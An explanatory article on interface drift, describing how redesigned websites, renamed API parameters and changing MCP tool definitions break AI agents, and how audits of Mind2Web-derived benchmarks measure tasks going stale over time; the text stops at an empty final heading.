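# How changing websites and APIs break AI agents that browse the web and use tools

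## What interface drift is and how it makes an agent fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task one action at a time. Many agents act through interfaces that someone else owns and can change at any time. A web agent clicks, types and reads on ordinary websites in a browser. A tool-using agent sends requests to software services, usually through an API (application programming interface), which is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs.

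Interface drift is a change in a web page or tool interface after developers have built, trained or tested an agent on it. If a shop moves its search box, or a calendar service renames the field for guests, the agent may fail at a task it used to complete. Drift also damages benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some tasks may become impossible, and some reference answers may go out of date. An agent's score can therefore fall even if the agent has not become worse, and much of the work in this field goes into finding out why a score fell.

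### How a web agent works

Agents run in a loop. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of agent designs, divides each round into five steps: the agent collects an observation, retrieves relevant items from its memory, proposes an action, checks it against a set of rules, and executes it. Execution changes the environment and the memory, and the next round starts from the updated state.

A web agent's observation is some version of the current page. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses four forms. The first is HTML, the source code from which the browser builds the page, which is complete but long. The second is the accessibility tree, a much shorter text outline of the page's elements and their roles, made for screen readers. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) describes it as limited to the elements that matter for presenting the content. The third is a screenshot. The fourth is a screenshot with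 a numbered mark on each element the agent can use, often with a matching list in text. In one such list from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark built on Salesforce's business software, number 2 is a search field and number 13 is the Object Manager tab.

Playwright is a widely used program for controlling browsers. Its documentation page *Snapshots* shows a full round on a small to-do list. The outline contains a text box with the reference e5 and a checkbox with the reference e10. To tick the checkbox, the model requests a click on e10. The browser tool performs the click and returns a new outline, and the model chooses its next action.

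These references last only as long as the page stays the same. Playwright recommends them over selectors, the rules that locate an element by its position or attributes in the page's code, because a reference points to the element the agent has just seen. If a button moves, a traditional script that looks for "the third button in the left column" breaks, but an agent that rereads the page at every step gets an outline with the button in its new place and may not be affected. The agent can still choose the wrong place to look or the wrong next step. Ishmam and Marino explain that web agents generally base these choices on the latest observation and their own earlier responses, rather than a full history of pages, which can be too long for the model or confuse it.

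A page can change in the seconds between when an agent reads it and when it acts. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests agents on pages that change while the model is still computing its response, such as when a notification vanishes, a login code expires, or a button shifts. If a notification stays up for 4 seconds and the agent's click arrives after 5.1, the click succeeds when the test pauses the clock during the computation and fails when the clock keeps running. Interface drift is the same kind of mismatch between the page the agent expects and the actual page, but it develops over weeks or years, and rereading the page does less to fix it.

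### How a tool-using agent works

A tool-using agent gets a written description of what it can call instead of a page to look at. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for such descriptions. The tools section of its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather service as an example. The client, the program that runs the agent, requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, a sentence on what it does, and a schema (the formal description of its parameters). For the tool `get_weather`, the schema lists one required text parameter, `location`.

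The client shows these entries to the model along with the user's request. The model writes a call that names the tool and sets `location` to "New York", the client sends it, and the server replies with the temperature and sky conditions. The model reads the reply and either makes another call or answers the user. The list of tools the model chooses from is called the candidate tool set.

A web agent can see the website it operates, but a tool-using agent relies on a description of a service whose inner workings it can't see. The description may stop matching the service, and the agent has no direct way to tell.

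### What can change

The table groups the changes by what they affect. The examples of renamed fields and reversed priorities come from *Experience Rot*, for which Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built pairs of small services that differ in one such detail.

| Interface | What changes | Example | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page | Appearance | An icon replaces the word "Search" | An agent that works from screenshots may miss the control |
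| Page | Underlying code | The same button gets a new identifier | Stored selectors find nothing, though a human visitor sees no difference |
| Page | Order of steps | Checkout asks for a postcode before it shows delivery options | A recorded sequence of clicks no longer fits |
| Page | Removed feature | The colour filter disappears | The task needs a longer route, or has none |
| Tool | Wording | A description gains a new sentence or keeps an outdated example | The model picks another tool or copies an old field name |
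| Tool | Parameter names and structure | `attendees` becomes `guests` | The service rejects or ignores the old field |
| Tool | Added or removed tools | A second, similar search tool joins the list | The model calls the wrong one |
| Tool | Retired endpoint | One address of the API stops working | Every call to it fails |
| Tool | Behaviour under the same schema | Priority 1 turns from highest to lowest | The service accepts the call and does the wrong thing |

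In practice these changes happen together. *SKILL.nb* (2026) moves 180 test tasks from version 15 of GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, to versions 16 and 18.9. The upgrades change the page's code, its selectors and the flow from page to page at once, while what users want to do stays the same.

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) gives a more formal definition for tools. It writes an interface as *I* = (*d*, *s*, *C*), where *d* is the description, *s* the schema and *C* the candidate tool set. Drift is an operator Δ = δ<sub>c</sub> ∘ δ<sub>s</sub> ∘ δ<sub>d</sub>, which edits the description, then the schema, then the candidate set. Experimenters can apply one edit at a time to see which causes failures. The definition covers only harmless rewordings, renamings and additions that leave the tool's function unchanged,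 so it excludes changes such as a retired endpoint or a reversed priority scale. The paper compares its edits with 11 entries from the official change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched edits to documentation or parameters, three resembled changes to the candidate set, and two were restructurings too large for the scheme. Eleven entries are too few to estimate proportions, but they suggest that the definition excludes some changes that real APIs undergo.

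An API's responses can change, as can the requests it accepts. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which GitHub's API starts returning data in a new format with several fields missing, so that the agent's calls return errors or the agent cannot parse the response. It also counts language model upgrades as a source of interface drift. It seems better to treat those separately, since a new model is a change in the agent, and the site or service may not have changed.

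In content drift, by contrast, the data that an interface returns changes while the interface works as before. For example, a price rises, a listing expires or a new date appears. If repeating the old steps still leads to the current correct answer, only the content has changed. The two kinds of drift can overlap, because a product that sells out may also lose its "Add to basket" button.

### Where the old interface survives

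A change to an interface can make an agent fail only if something in the agent still reflects the earlier version. This can happen in four main places.

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can only reflect a website as it was before training ended. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can tie the model more closely to one layout. Ishmam and Marino report that agents working from text become brittle after fine-tuning on a single version of a site. They also point out that current models have probably trained on more sites in today's style than in older ones, so a redesign in the current style could help.

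Examples in the prompt also go out of date. Developers often include a sample call to show the model what a good one looks like. If the service later renames a parameter, the sample still has the old name, and nothing forces anyone to correct it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues simulate this by adding examples with old field names to otherwise current tool descriptions.

Information the agent stored from earlier work can also go out of date: selectors, notes, saved scripts, and whole workflows. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) calls reusable skills and plans procedural memory, and warns that stale recall can be worse than no recall. In the GitLab test, memories from version 15 often contained click identifiers and layout-dependent procedures that didn't match the upgraded site. A long conversation can have the same effect without any separate memory. Xu and colleagues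 describe an agent that had scheduled a meeting using the field `attendees`. The service then renamed the field to `guests`. The model was given the updated tool definition, but it still followed the earlier example and wrote `attendees` again.

The last place is a cached tool list. A client that fetches the list once, at the start of a session, may keep offering the model tools that no longer exist. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a server states how long a client may treat the list as fresh, for example five minutes. This is only a hint, because the server may change its tools sooner. A server can also announce a change, which makes the cached copy stale at once, but the announcement reaches only clients that have opened a long-lived connection for it. McCaffrey (2026), who proposed the time limit in *TTL for List Results*, argues against relying on announcements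 alone because many clients and servers have trouble keeping these connections open.

Under the rules, a client may also fetch the list early if it has reason to suspect a change, for example after an unexpected error about an unknown method or invalid parameters. If the service accepts a call but misinterprets it, the client does not get this signal.

### Three outcomes that look like one failure

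Suppose a hardware shop sells through a website and several stores. In March, a tester writes this task: find the cheapest cordless drill available for pickup at the Riverside store. The reference answer is a £49 model. The reference trajectory, the recorded steps that solved the task, is to open the drills page, tick "Store pickup" in the left column, choose Riverside, sort by price, and read the first result.

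In April the shop moves the pickup filter into a panel behind a button above the results. Stock and prices have not changed, and a human visitor finds the filter within seconds. An agent with a stored selector for the left column finds nothing there, skips the filter, and reports a £39 drill that the shop only sends by post. The task is still possible, so the failing score is fair. A second agent rereads the page, opens the panel and gives the correct answer, £49. It passes if the scorer compares answers, but fails if the scorer compares steps with the reference trajectory, because it never clicked in the left column.

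In June the shop removes the filter, along with all information about stock in individual stores, so the task becomes impossible. The best an agent can do is report that the website no longer shows this information, but a scorer that expects "£49" fails that report and passes an agent that guesses the £49 drill. If the shop had removed only the filter and the product pages still listed stock by store, an agent could have completed the task more slowly by opening them one by one. A failed click is weak evidence that a task is impossible, so someone has to search the site for other routes before concluding that it is.

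Now suppose the shop had left the filter where it was in March, but the Riverside store had sold its last £49 drill. An agent follows every step of the reference trajectory and reports the next cheapest drill, at £55. The agent is right, but the scorer again records a failure because the reference answer is out of date. This is content drift, in which the information on the site changes while the interface stays the same.

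Each of these cases appears as a zero in a results table, but the April failure calls for a better agent, the June task should be removed from the benchmark, and the task whose drill sold out needs only a new reference answer. A task is stale if nobody can do it as written, or if its reference answer or trajectory is no longer right.

Tests of tool use have the same problem. After a service renames a parameter, a correct call no longer matches the recorded one, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues update the reference call with the new names before scoring. They inspected 13 calls, from three models, that their scorer had counted as failures even after an attempt at repair. They judged 11 of them to be correct apart from format or phrasing, such as "the office" where the reference had "Office". Those 11 mismatches came from strict text matching rather than drift.

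### Reported errors and silent failures

An agent's chance of recovering from a failure depends heavily on the feedback it receives. In *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark for web agents in several languages, clicking an element that does not exist produces an error message in the agent's next observation, so the agent can look again. The Model Context Protocol distinguishes two kinds of tool error. Protocol errors cover problems such as a call to an unknown tool, which models are less likely to fix, according to the specification. Tool execution errors carry feedback a model can act on, such as a message that a departure date must be in the future. Clients should pass these errors to the model so that it can correct the call.

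In a silent failure, a service accepts a call or a page accepts a click, but the wrong thing happens and no error appears. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a people-search service that returned 28,417 records for the seniority level `vp` and none for `vice_president`. Both replies carried HTTP status 200, the code for success, and neither contained an error. An agent that used `vice_president` would conclude that no such people exist. (The researchers work at Monid and reached the services through its platform.) The people-search service had not changed between the two calls. But if a service that treats unknown values this way renamed `vp`, every agent that still used the old term would get an empty list and no warning.

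Web pages can fail silently as well. The invented shop might keep its pickup filter but make it default to the nearest store instead of prompting for one. An agent that ticks the box then gets a plausible list of drills for the wrong store.

A benchmark's scorer eventually catches most such mistakes, but there is no scorer in ordinary use. When the agent described by Xu and colleagues sent `attendees` to the calendar service, which now used `guests`, the service stored an event without participants, and the agent told the user it had scheduled the meeting.

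### Three settings for a test

Testers can run an agent on saved pages, on a copy of a site they control, or on the real site. This choice strongly affects how much they can learn about drift.

A frozen snapshot is a copy of web pages saved at one moment. Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, includes such snapshots. Because the saved pages never change, scores from different years stay comparable and the reference solutions stay valid. But a snapshot contains no drift, so a high score doesn't show that the agent could use the site today. An agent also can't proceed if it tries a valid route whose pages weren't saved. For studying drift, a snapshot is mainly useful as a dated baseline to compare with the current site.

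A sandbox site is a working copy or imitation of a website that testers host themselves and can reset. Of the three settings, only this one can isolate the effect of a particular change, because testers can change one thing, keep the tasks and data fixed, and run the same agent again. The benchmark by Ishmam and Marino does this with several designs of the same sites. However, the testers usually choose the change, and it may not resemble the redesigns companies make. The GitLab experiment in *SKILL.nb* partly avoids this problem, since the testers controlled the installation but GitLab's own developers had made the changes. Copies also take up a lot of storage. The Wikipedia copy in WebArena, a well-known sandbox benchmark, takes up 89 gigabytes, and each further version needs more space.

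A test on simulated tools can miss silent failures that an agent would meet in use. Li and colleagues point out that a simulated service replies in line with the real one's documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service will discard a parameter without warning.

Testing on a live site exposes an agent to the mix of changes that real sites undergo, but the testers can't control that drift. If the agent's score falls between spring and autumn, the site may have been redesigned, changed its stock or prices, removed a feature, started blocking automated visitors, or done several of these. The score alone doesn't show which, so someone has to attempt the failed tasks by hand at about the same time as the agent, and check whether each task is still possible and what the right answer now is.

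## How often websites and APIs change: change logs and the record of older automation

How much interface drift affects an agent depends on how often the services it uses change and what kind of changes they make. A calendar service could add an optional field every month without affecting an agent, but renaming one required field could stop the agent from booking anything. Changes to APIs are better recorded than changes to websites, because many developers publish a machine-readable description of their API and keep its past versions. For websites, the longest record comes from people who automated them before language-model agents existed, either by recording browser tests or by writing programs to extract data from pages.

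### Breaking changes in web APIs

OpenAPI is a common format for describing a web API. A description lists each path (the part of the address that identifies an endpoint) and the fields that a request may contain and a response returns. Serbout and Pautasso (2023), in *An empirical study of Web API versioning practices*, traced the histories of 7,114 such descriptions in open-source GitHub repositories. About a third (2,390) changed their version number at least once. When developers published new stable versions, they did so every 18.2 days on average. That average probably doesn't apply to the best-known commercial APIs, because open-source projects may move faster than a large payment company would. An unchanged version number is also weak evidence of a stable API, since developers kept editing many of these files without updating it.

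*How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?* (Serbout and Pautasso, 2024) compared successive versions of 3,075 APIs and sorted the differences into 195 types. It classed 96 types as breaking an existing client program and 66 as harmless. The effect of the other 33 depends on how strict the client or the service is. For example, a new field in a response breaks only a client that rejects fields it doesn't recognise. At least one breaking change occurred in 2,148 of the APIs (70%), or in 2,487 (81%) if every ambiguous change counts as breaking.

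These percentages describe APIs under active development. The researchers started from 14,489 APIs with a long enough history and consistent version numbers, and kept only those that had released at least one new version with a functional change. An agent using an API picked at random from the larger group would probably meet breaking changes less often.

The table lists six of the more widespread breaking changes, with counts from the study. The effects on agents are inferences, because the study was written with ordinary client programs in mind.

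| Change | APIs affected, of 3,075 | Likely effect on an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Path removed without deprecation | 1,211 | Calls to that address fail |
| Type of a response field changed | 714 | Often small, since the model reads the reply as text, though code around the model may fail |
| Parameter in the path removed | 678 | An address in the old form stops working |
| Type of a request field changed | 448 | The service may reject a value in the old format |
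| Required field removed from the response | 409 | The agent may lack a fact it needs for its next step |
| New required field in the request | 339 | A call copied from an old example is incomplete |

Renaming and reorganisation may account for many breaking changes. *Web API Fragility* (2014) cites five case studies by Dig and Johnson in which over 80% of the changes that broke an API were refactorings, where developers restructured the interface without intending to change what it does. After such a change, the capability an agent needs still exists, but under another name or in another place.

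A change that is harmless to a conventional program can still break an agent. A program ignores a new optional parameter unless its developer updates the code, but a model receives the parameter in the schema and may fill it in. In an example from *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a train-ticket tool gained optional minimum and maximum prices. GPT-5.4 set both to zero, and the tool found no trains. Under Serbout and Pautasso's scheme, that addition would count as harmless.

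### Notice before an endpoint disappears

Providers have two standard ways to warn clients about changes. They can mark an operation as deprecated, which means it still works but will be removed, sometimes on a stated date. They can also use the version number. Under semantic versioning, versions have the form major.minor.patch, and the provider raises the major number only for incompatible changes, so old calls should still work after a move from 2.3.1 to 2.4.0.

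In the GitHub sample, clients can't rely on deprecation notices or major version numbers to warn them of breaking changes. As the table shows, 1,211 APIs removed a path without deprecating it first. These removals appeared in 246 major upgrades, but also in 629 minor and 557 patch upgrades, where clients had no reason to expect them. Serbout and Pautasso found only 517 APIs that made breaking changes and always raised the major version number for them. On the strict reading, the figure is 180.

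Developers describe their own practice more favourably. In the interviews for *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023), all 17 participants said they raise the version number when they introduce a breaking change. Both findings could be right, because the interviewees were describing a policy and the GitHub sample may include many projects with no outside users to warn. The interviewees also said they add compatible changes, such as new endpoints, to the current version, so a client may find new operations under an unchanged version number.

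*API Versioning Best Practices* (2026), published by the API directory publicapis.dev, reports that of 225 public APIs counted in October 2026, 84 declared no version and 17 marked at least one operation as deprecated. The directory did the count itself, without peer review. The low number of deprecations may mean that few of these providers were about to retire anything, or that they announce retirements by email or in a change log instead.

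Neither count shows how many weeks or months a client gets to adapt. Developers have long complained about the lack of notice. *Web API Growing Pains* (Espinha, Zaidman and Gross, 2014) quotes one who wrote that "APIs randomly change without warning". Even a long notice period helps an agent only indirectly, because the notice goes to a human developer, who has to find and correct the prompts, saved examples and scripts that mention the old endpoint.

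### A rename at Stripe and an audit of eleven entries

Change logs record individual changes. In July 2025, for example, the payments company Stripe used its change log to announce a new name for the parameter that controls custom settlement timing in its balance settings API. Settlement timing is how long a merchant waits before money from a payment becomes available.

Suppose a merchant wants a seven-day wait. With invented field names, the body of the request would change like this:

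- Before: `{"wait_days": 7}`
- After: `{"custom_wait_days": 7}`

The rename doesn't change the setting's value or purpose. If an agent copies the old name from a saved call and the service ignores it, the wait before the merchant is paid stays the same, and the merchant may find out only when money arrives on the wrong day. A provider may also keep the earlier version running for clients that ask for it, in which case the rename causes no problems until someone upgrades.

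Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite the Stripe entry in their audit of 11 change-log items published between 2022 and 2026 by Stripe and Notion, a maker of workplace software. Six items matched edits to descriptions or parameters, two were larger restructurings, and in the other three the vendor had added or merged neighbouring tools or endpoints.

Two companies that keep careful public change logs are hardly a random sample of all providers. Even if the items were a random sample, six out of 11 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 23% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval), and the two restructurings with a share from about 2% to 52%. The audit also gives no rate, which would require counting every entry over a fixed period, and a change log omits whatever the vendor didn't announce. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept most of these limits. They present their edits as a compact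 model of common changes and don't claim to have measured how often each kind happens.

### Tool definitions on MCP servers

Liu and colleagues provide a much larger count for tools that agents call through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers published as software packages, about 18 per server, and compared the tools in each server's first version with those in its latest. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, so fewer than half were unchanged.

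Liu and colleagues ordered the changes by release rather than by date, so their figures don't convert directly into a monthly rate. But the protocol dates only from 2024, so all these changes took place within about two years. The sample is also biased toward servers whose developers had kept them in working order, because the researchers first downloaded 1,461 packages and dropped those they couldn't get running before studying the 515.

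The most frequent changes were small. The six leading kinds were:

- a new description for a tool
- a new tool
- a new description for a parameter
- a new optional parameter
- a replacement for an existing tool
- a new tool description together with a new optional parameter

Outright removal of a tool was not among the six most common changes. The same six were the most common both in the published packages and in the servers the researchers observed on Smithery, a hosting platform, although developers on Smithery changed parameters more often than whole tools. Over successive versions, servers also tended to gain tools and parameters, and their descriptions grew longer. An agent that connects to the same server a year later will therefore usually have more to read and more tools to choose from.

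Hosted servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested servers from 1,869 repositories every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They attribute the decline mainly to deployment failures caused by incompatible updates, because two error codes, "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error", were common. This is plausible, but an abandoned or badly configured server could return the same codes, and more than a quarter of the servers were already failing in the first week.

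All of these counts come from published code and public servers. To estimate from them how often tasks fail, an agent's operator would also need to know which tools the agent calls, how often, and whether it still has anything stored from an older version.

### Why recorded browser tests break

Software teams have long tested websites with record-and-replay tools. The tool records a tester's clicks and keystrokes during a task, then repeats them on every new version of the site. These recordings give a rough history of website change, because the testers who maintain them notice when one stops working.

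Hammoudi (2016), in *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, collected 300 versions of five open-source web applications and recorded tests on the earliest version of each. She ran the tests on each later version in turn, noting the cause of every breakage and repairing the tests before moving on. She sorted the 722 breakages into a taxonomy. Three more applications, with 153 versions, added 343 breakages, all of which fit the existing categories. In total, the tests broke 1,065 times over 453 versions, a little more than twice per version. That average depends on how many tests she recorded, so it doesn't measure how often websites change in general.

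The taxonomy begins with selectors, which Hammoudi calls locators. Some rely on an element's attributes, such as its identifier or visible text, and fail when a developer changes them. Others rely on the element's position. In her example, a script fills in a form for registering a car on a university campus, and one recorded step clicks the fifth input on the page, the Submit button. If the university added a box for a phone number below the name, the fifth input would become the button for "Female". The script would select that option instead of submitting the form, and the click would produce no error.

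The other four categories are:

- values, for example when an option disappears from a drop-down list or a text field no longer accepts the old input
- page reloads that become necessary or unnecessary
- login sessions that become longer or shorter
- pop-up boxes that appear or disappear

Hammoudi studied fairly small open-source applications, while *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covers large commercial sites. The researchers turned tasks from the 2023 Mind2Web collection into 2,052 automated tests. For each step, they chose the most stable selector available, trying an element's identifier first and its position on the page last. They left out 17 of Mind2Web's 137 websites because the sites had shut down or blocked automated visitors. They ran a selection of the tests on the remaining live sites and repaired those that failed. Within six months, 81.7% of the repaired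 tests had broken again.

That figure overstates how quickly websites change. A test fails if any of its steps fails, and the average Mind2Web task has about seven steps. If the steps broke independently, a failure rate of roughly one in five per step would break about 80% of the tests. Zhang and colleagues also count some failures that are unrelated to a redesign. On the travel site Agoda, a script that sets the ages of two children can look for "7 years old" before the first child's menu has closed, find the option in the wrong menu, and fail when that menu disappears. This can happen on a page that hasn't changed since the tester wrote the script.

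Repaired tests are also unrepresentative, since each had already broken once. They probably come disproportionately from sites that change often or are hard to automate.

### Repairing scrapers after a redesign

A scraper, called a wrapper in the older literature, is a program that extracts particular data from web pages, such as the price and title of each book in a shop. After a redesign, it may find nothing or return the wrong text. Its owner then has to notice that the output is wrong and find the data on the new page.

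Lerman, Minton and Knoblock (2003), in *Wrapper Maintenance*, treated detecting changes and repairing wrappers as separate machine learning tasks. Their detection method found 35 of 37 changes that affected a wrapper and made 16 mistakes. Each false alarm means that someone has to check the wrapper or that an unnecessary repair begins. Their repair method relearned the extraction rules from the changed pages. On ten web sources, 90% of what the repaired wrappers extracted was correct (precision), and they recovered 80% of the data they should have found (recall).

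So automatic recovery from a redesign was possible well before language models, for a narrow kind of task. A scraper only has to find the same fields as before, without taking any actions on the site. Language models have since widened the range of repairs. Zhang and colleagues gave models the sort of information a human tester would use, including the test's code, its error output and an annotated screenshot. The models repaired a substantial portion of the broken browser tests, although the more complex failures still needed human expertise.

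### Changed workflows and A/B tests

A language-model agent that rereads the page at every step avoids much of this trouble with selectors, unless it has stored some from earlier runs. Rereading helps less when the site changes what a visitor has to do. If the university in Hammoudi's example starts asking for a scan of the driver's licence before it shows the form, the agent can read the request but can't continue unless the user has given it the scan. If registration moves from the parking page to the student's account page, the agent has to search for it, and may run out of its allowed number of actions or give up and report that registration isn't available. Some of Hammoudi's other categories cause similar trouble. If a drop-down list no longer includes the user's make of car, the agent can't select it, and a shorter login session could expire while a slow agent is still working.

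Two visitors can also see different interfaces on the same day. Companies often test a redesign by showing it to a random share of visitors and comparing how the groups behave, which is called A/B testing. If a shop shows a new checkout to half of its visitors, and an agent can complete only the old one, the agent will succeed in about ten of twenty runs that each use a fresh browser profile. The tester might blame randomness in the model, or conclude that the site changed between runs, though both versions were live throughout. Saving the page outline or a screenshot from every run would reveal the two checkouts. Reusing a single browser profile could hide them, because sites commonly use a cookie to keep each visitor in the same group, so all twenty runs would succeed or all would fail.

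## Old web tasks tried again on today's websites

A broken browser test shows that a page has changed, but a visitor may still be able to complete the same task. Finding out how many old tasks can still be done requires trying them again on the live sites. Researchers have done this more than once with Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites. Some also ran the same agents on both the saved pages and the live sites, which gives a rough first indication of whether agents do worse on the live web.

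### How people wrote and recorded the tasks

In *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) chose 137 websites popular in the United States, covering travel, shopping, services, entertainment and information. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each worker saw a site, a short description of it and a few sample tasks, and then proposed new tasks. These had to state a goal without listing the steps. For example, "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?" would qualify, but an instruction to type the city into the location field and choose the right tab would not.

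The workers then carried out their tasks in a browser with a recording tool. At each step, the worker selected an element on the page and clicked it, typed into it, or picked an option from a list. The tool saved the page's code, its layout, and the network traffic. The researchers checked every recording. They discarded 61 of the 2,411 tasks, reworded 390, and removed unnecessary steps from 187. The remaining 2,350 tasks take 7.3 actions on average.

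Each task has a written goal, a reference trajectory and a set of frozen snapshots. The snapshots never change, but the goal becomes impossible if the site drops a feature the task depends on, and the trajectory can go out of date as soon as the site moves a button.

At each step, an agent tested on the snapshots gets the saved page and the correct earlier actions and has to predict the next action, so it doesn't really browse. A step counts as correct only if both the element and the operation match the recording, and a task succeeds only if every step is correct. The model with the best step score got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar sites, but completed only 5.2% of the tasks.

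Deng and colleagues knew that this method would mark some agents wrong for taking another valid route, but they expected systems trained on the snapshots to transfer readily to live websites.

### About a year later, 12% of tasks had expired

Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, turned part of Mind2Web into a live benchmark. They first excluded every task whose description depended on a particular date or time. They then took 780 of the remaining tasks, 601 from the training set and 179 from one of the test sets, and annotators attempted them on the real sites. The results were:

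- 96 tasks (12%) no longer applied, because the site's content or the way it worked had changed
- 142 tasks were ambiguous, or the annotators couldn't clearly define the steps that every solution must include
- 542 tasks were usable, 51 of them after a revision of the instructions

Only the 96 expired tasks are evidence of ageing, since an ambiguous description was probably just as ambiguous when the worker wrote it.

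The 542 usable tasks became Mind2Web-Live. Its scorer checks for "key nodes", the steps that every route to the goal must include, instead of comparing each step with the recording. For example, one task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent can arrive from the homepage or a search engine, and can choose the genre before or after sorting the list. Whichever route it takes, it must reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort, and the scorer gives a point for each of these steps.

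Pan and colleagues designed the checks to survive redesigns. Where possible, the scorer checks the page's address, which often stays the same when the layout changes. In a task about parking with free wi-fi on Yelp, for example, it looks for the wi-fi filter in the address. Some steps don't change the address, such as adding all the extra content for the game Dota 2 to a basket on Steam. For that step the scorer relies on a selector, which can break as it does in a recorded browser test. Annotators can also miss a valid way to complete a task, and the scorer then fails an agent that uses it.

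The researchers kept checking the tasks for three months. A program replayed the recorded actions and reported any that no longer worked, and a person reviewed the reports. Of the 542 tasks, seven had expired and the recorded trajectories of 11 others had changed, a total of 18 (3.3%). The researchers deleted the seven expired tasks and re-recorded the 11 that had changed. This took about half as much human work per task as the original annotation.

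At that pace, about 5% of tasks would expire each year, less than half the 12% in the first audit. Seven cases are too few to tell whether the difference is real, since they are compatible with anything from about 2% to 11% a year. One would also expect a lower rate the second time, because the 542 tasks had already survived about a year and were the ones whose steps were clear enough to define.

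Both rates are far below the failure rate of the repaired browser tests that Zhang and colleagues built from Mind2Web tasks. Most of those tests broke again within six months. A script depends on particular elements of a page, while a task only needs the site to keep offering the service. The replay program used by Pan and colleagues also tried to match elements that had changed, so it probably tolerated small edits that would stop an ordinary script. An agent that replays stored steps is therefore exposed to the faster rate at which scripts break, while an agent that rereads each page is exposed mainly to the slower rate at which tasks stop being possible.

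### About two years later, 47% were invalid or out of date

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) drew 650 tasks at random from the original Mind2Web and checked whether they still worked. They report a combined figure of 47%, or roughly 305, that were either invalid or had an outdated reference trajectory.

The audit was a step towards a new live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites. The researchers used three filters to decide what to leave out:

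- ambiguous tasks, whose instructions allow several interpretations
- invalid tasks, which nobody can complete any more because the site's structure has changed, a necessary feature has gone, or the task itself is outdated
- tasks on sites with strong protection against bots, such as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs

The third filter makes sense for a benchmark of agents, but it removes tasks that a person could still do.

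Of the 300 tasks, the researchers kept 167 from Mind2Web unchanged, rewrote another 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for high-traffic websites. The rewrites mostly changed a requirement to make the task solvable again or removed an ambiguity. Three-quarters of the benchmark therefore goes back to tasks that workers proposed for Mind2Web. About 345 of the 650 audited tasks had neither fault, but the researchers kept only 167 unchanged because they selected tasks that were as different from one another as possible.

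### Why 12% and 47% are not two points on a decay curve

The researchers counted different things in the two audits, so the results together don't establish that 12% of web tasks go stale in the first year and another 35% in the second. The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between the two figures.

| | Pan and colleagues | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
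| Tasks checked | 780, after removing those tied to a date or time | 650, drawn at random from the whole dataset |
| Task is impossible on the live site | Counted | Counted |
| Task is still possible, but the recorded path is out of date | Not counted as expired | Counted |
| Task names a date that has passed | Removed before the audit | Probably counted as outdated |
| Result | 12% | 47% |

Suppose one old task asks for a hotel room on a night in May 2023, a second uses a price filter the site has since moved, and a third uses a gift-wrapping option the site has since removed. Under the 2025 rules, all three count towards the 47%. Under the 2024 rules, the hotel task is left out of the sample, the price-filter task still counts as valid, and only the gift-wrapping task counts as expired.

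A rough calculation shows how much these rules could matter. Pan and colleagues took their 179 tasks from a test set that originally had 252. If the missing tasks were all tied to dates or times, about 29% of the set was time-dependent. In the three months of maintenance, 11 recorded trajectories changed for every seven tasks that expired. If that ratio also held in the earlier audit, its 96 expired tasks would have come with about 150 changed trajectories, making about 32% of the 780 tasks stale by the broader definition. Adding the time-dependent tasks would raise the share to about 50% of the whole dataset, even without a second year of website changes.

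That estimate shows that the counting rules alone could explain a gap of this size. It shouldn't replace either published figure, because it rests on a ratio between two small numbers and on a guess about why 73 tasks are missing. It also doesn't mean that websites stopped changing after 2024. Measuring a decay curve would require checking the same tasks by the same rules at several dates, and reporting changed paths separately from impossible tasks. The closest data come from Mind2Web-Live, but they cover only three months of maintenance and 18 changes.

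### Forty-nine replaced tasks in nine months

Xue and colleagues promised to replace tasks in the new benchmark, *Online-Mind2Web*, that became outdated or infeasible, and its dataset page logs these updates by date. The maintainers replaced six tasks on 5 April 2025, around the time of the paper's release, and 36 on 3 November 2025. They replaced ten more in four small batches, the last on 2 January 2026. Three tasks appear in both the April and November batches, so the 52 replacements affected 49 of the 300 tasks, or 16%, in about nine months.

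This figure is only a rough measure of interface drift. The November batch followed user feedback and included sites with CAPTCHA checks as well as tasks that were no longer valid. A task replaced that day may have stopped working months earlier, and broken tasks that nobody noticed aren't in the log. The figure also probably includes few tasks that could still be completed by a different route. The benchmark's automatic judge, WebJudge, assesses what the agent did and saw without comparing it with a recorded path, so the maintainers have little reason to replace such tasks.

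The maintainers try to choose replacement tasks on the same website with a similar number of steps. This helps keep old and new scores comparable. But a task on an unstable site may break again, which could be why three tasks had to be replaced twice.

Replacing tasks can also raise an agent's score without any improvement in the agent. If the 36 replaced tasks were all impossible just before the November update, an agent would have failed every one, and feasible replacements could raise its score by up to 12 percentage points. The real effect was probably smaller, because some agents may have been able to complete some of the old tasks, and no agent solves all the new ones. Still, a difference of a few points between a score from mid-2025 and one from 2026 could come from the change of tasks.

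### Scores on saved pages and live sites

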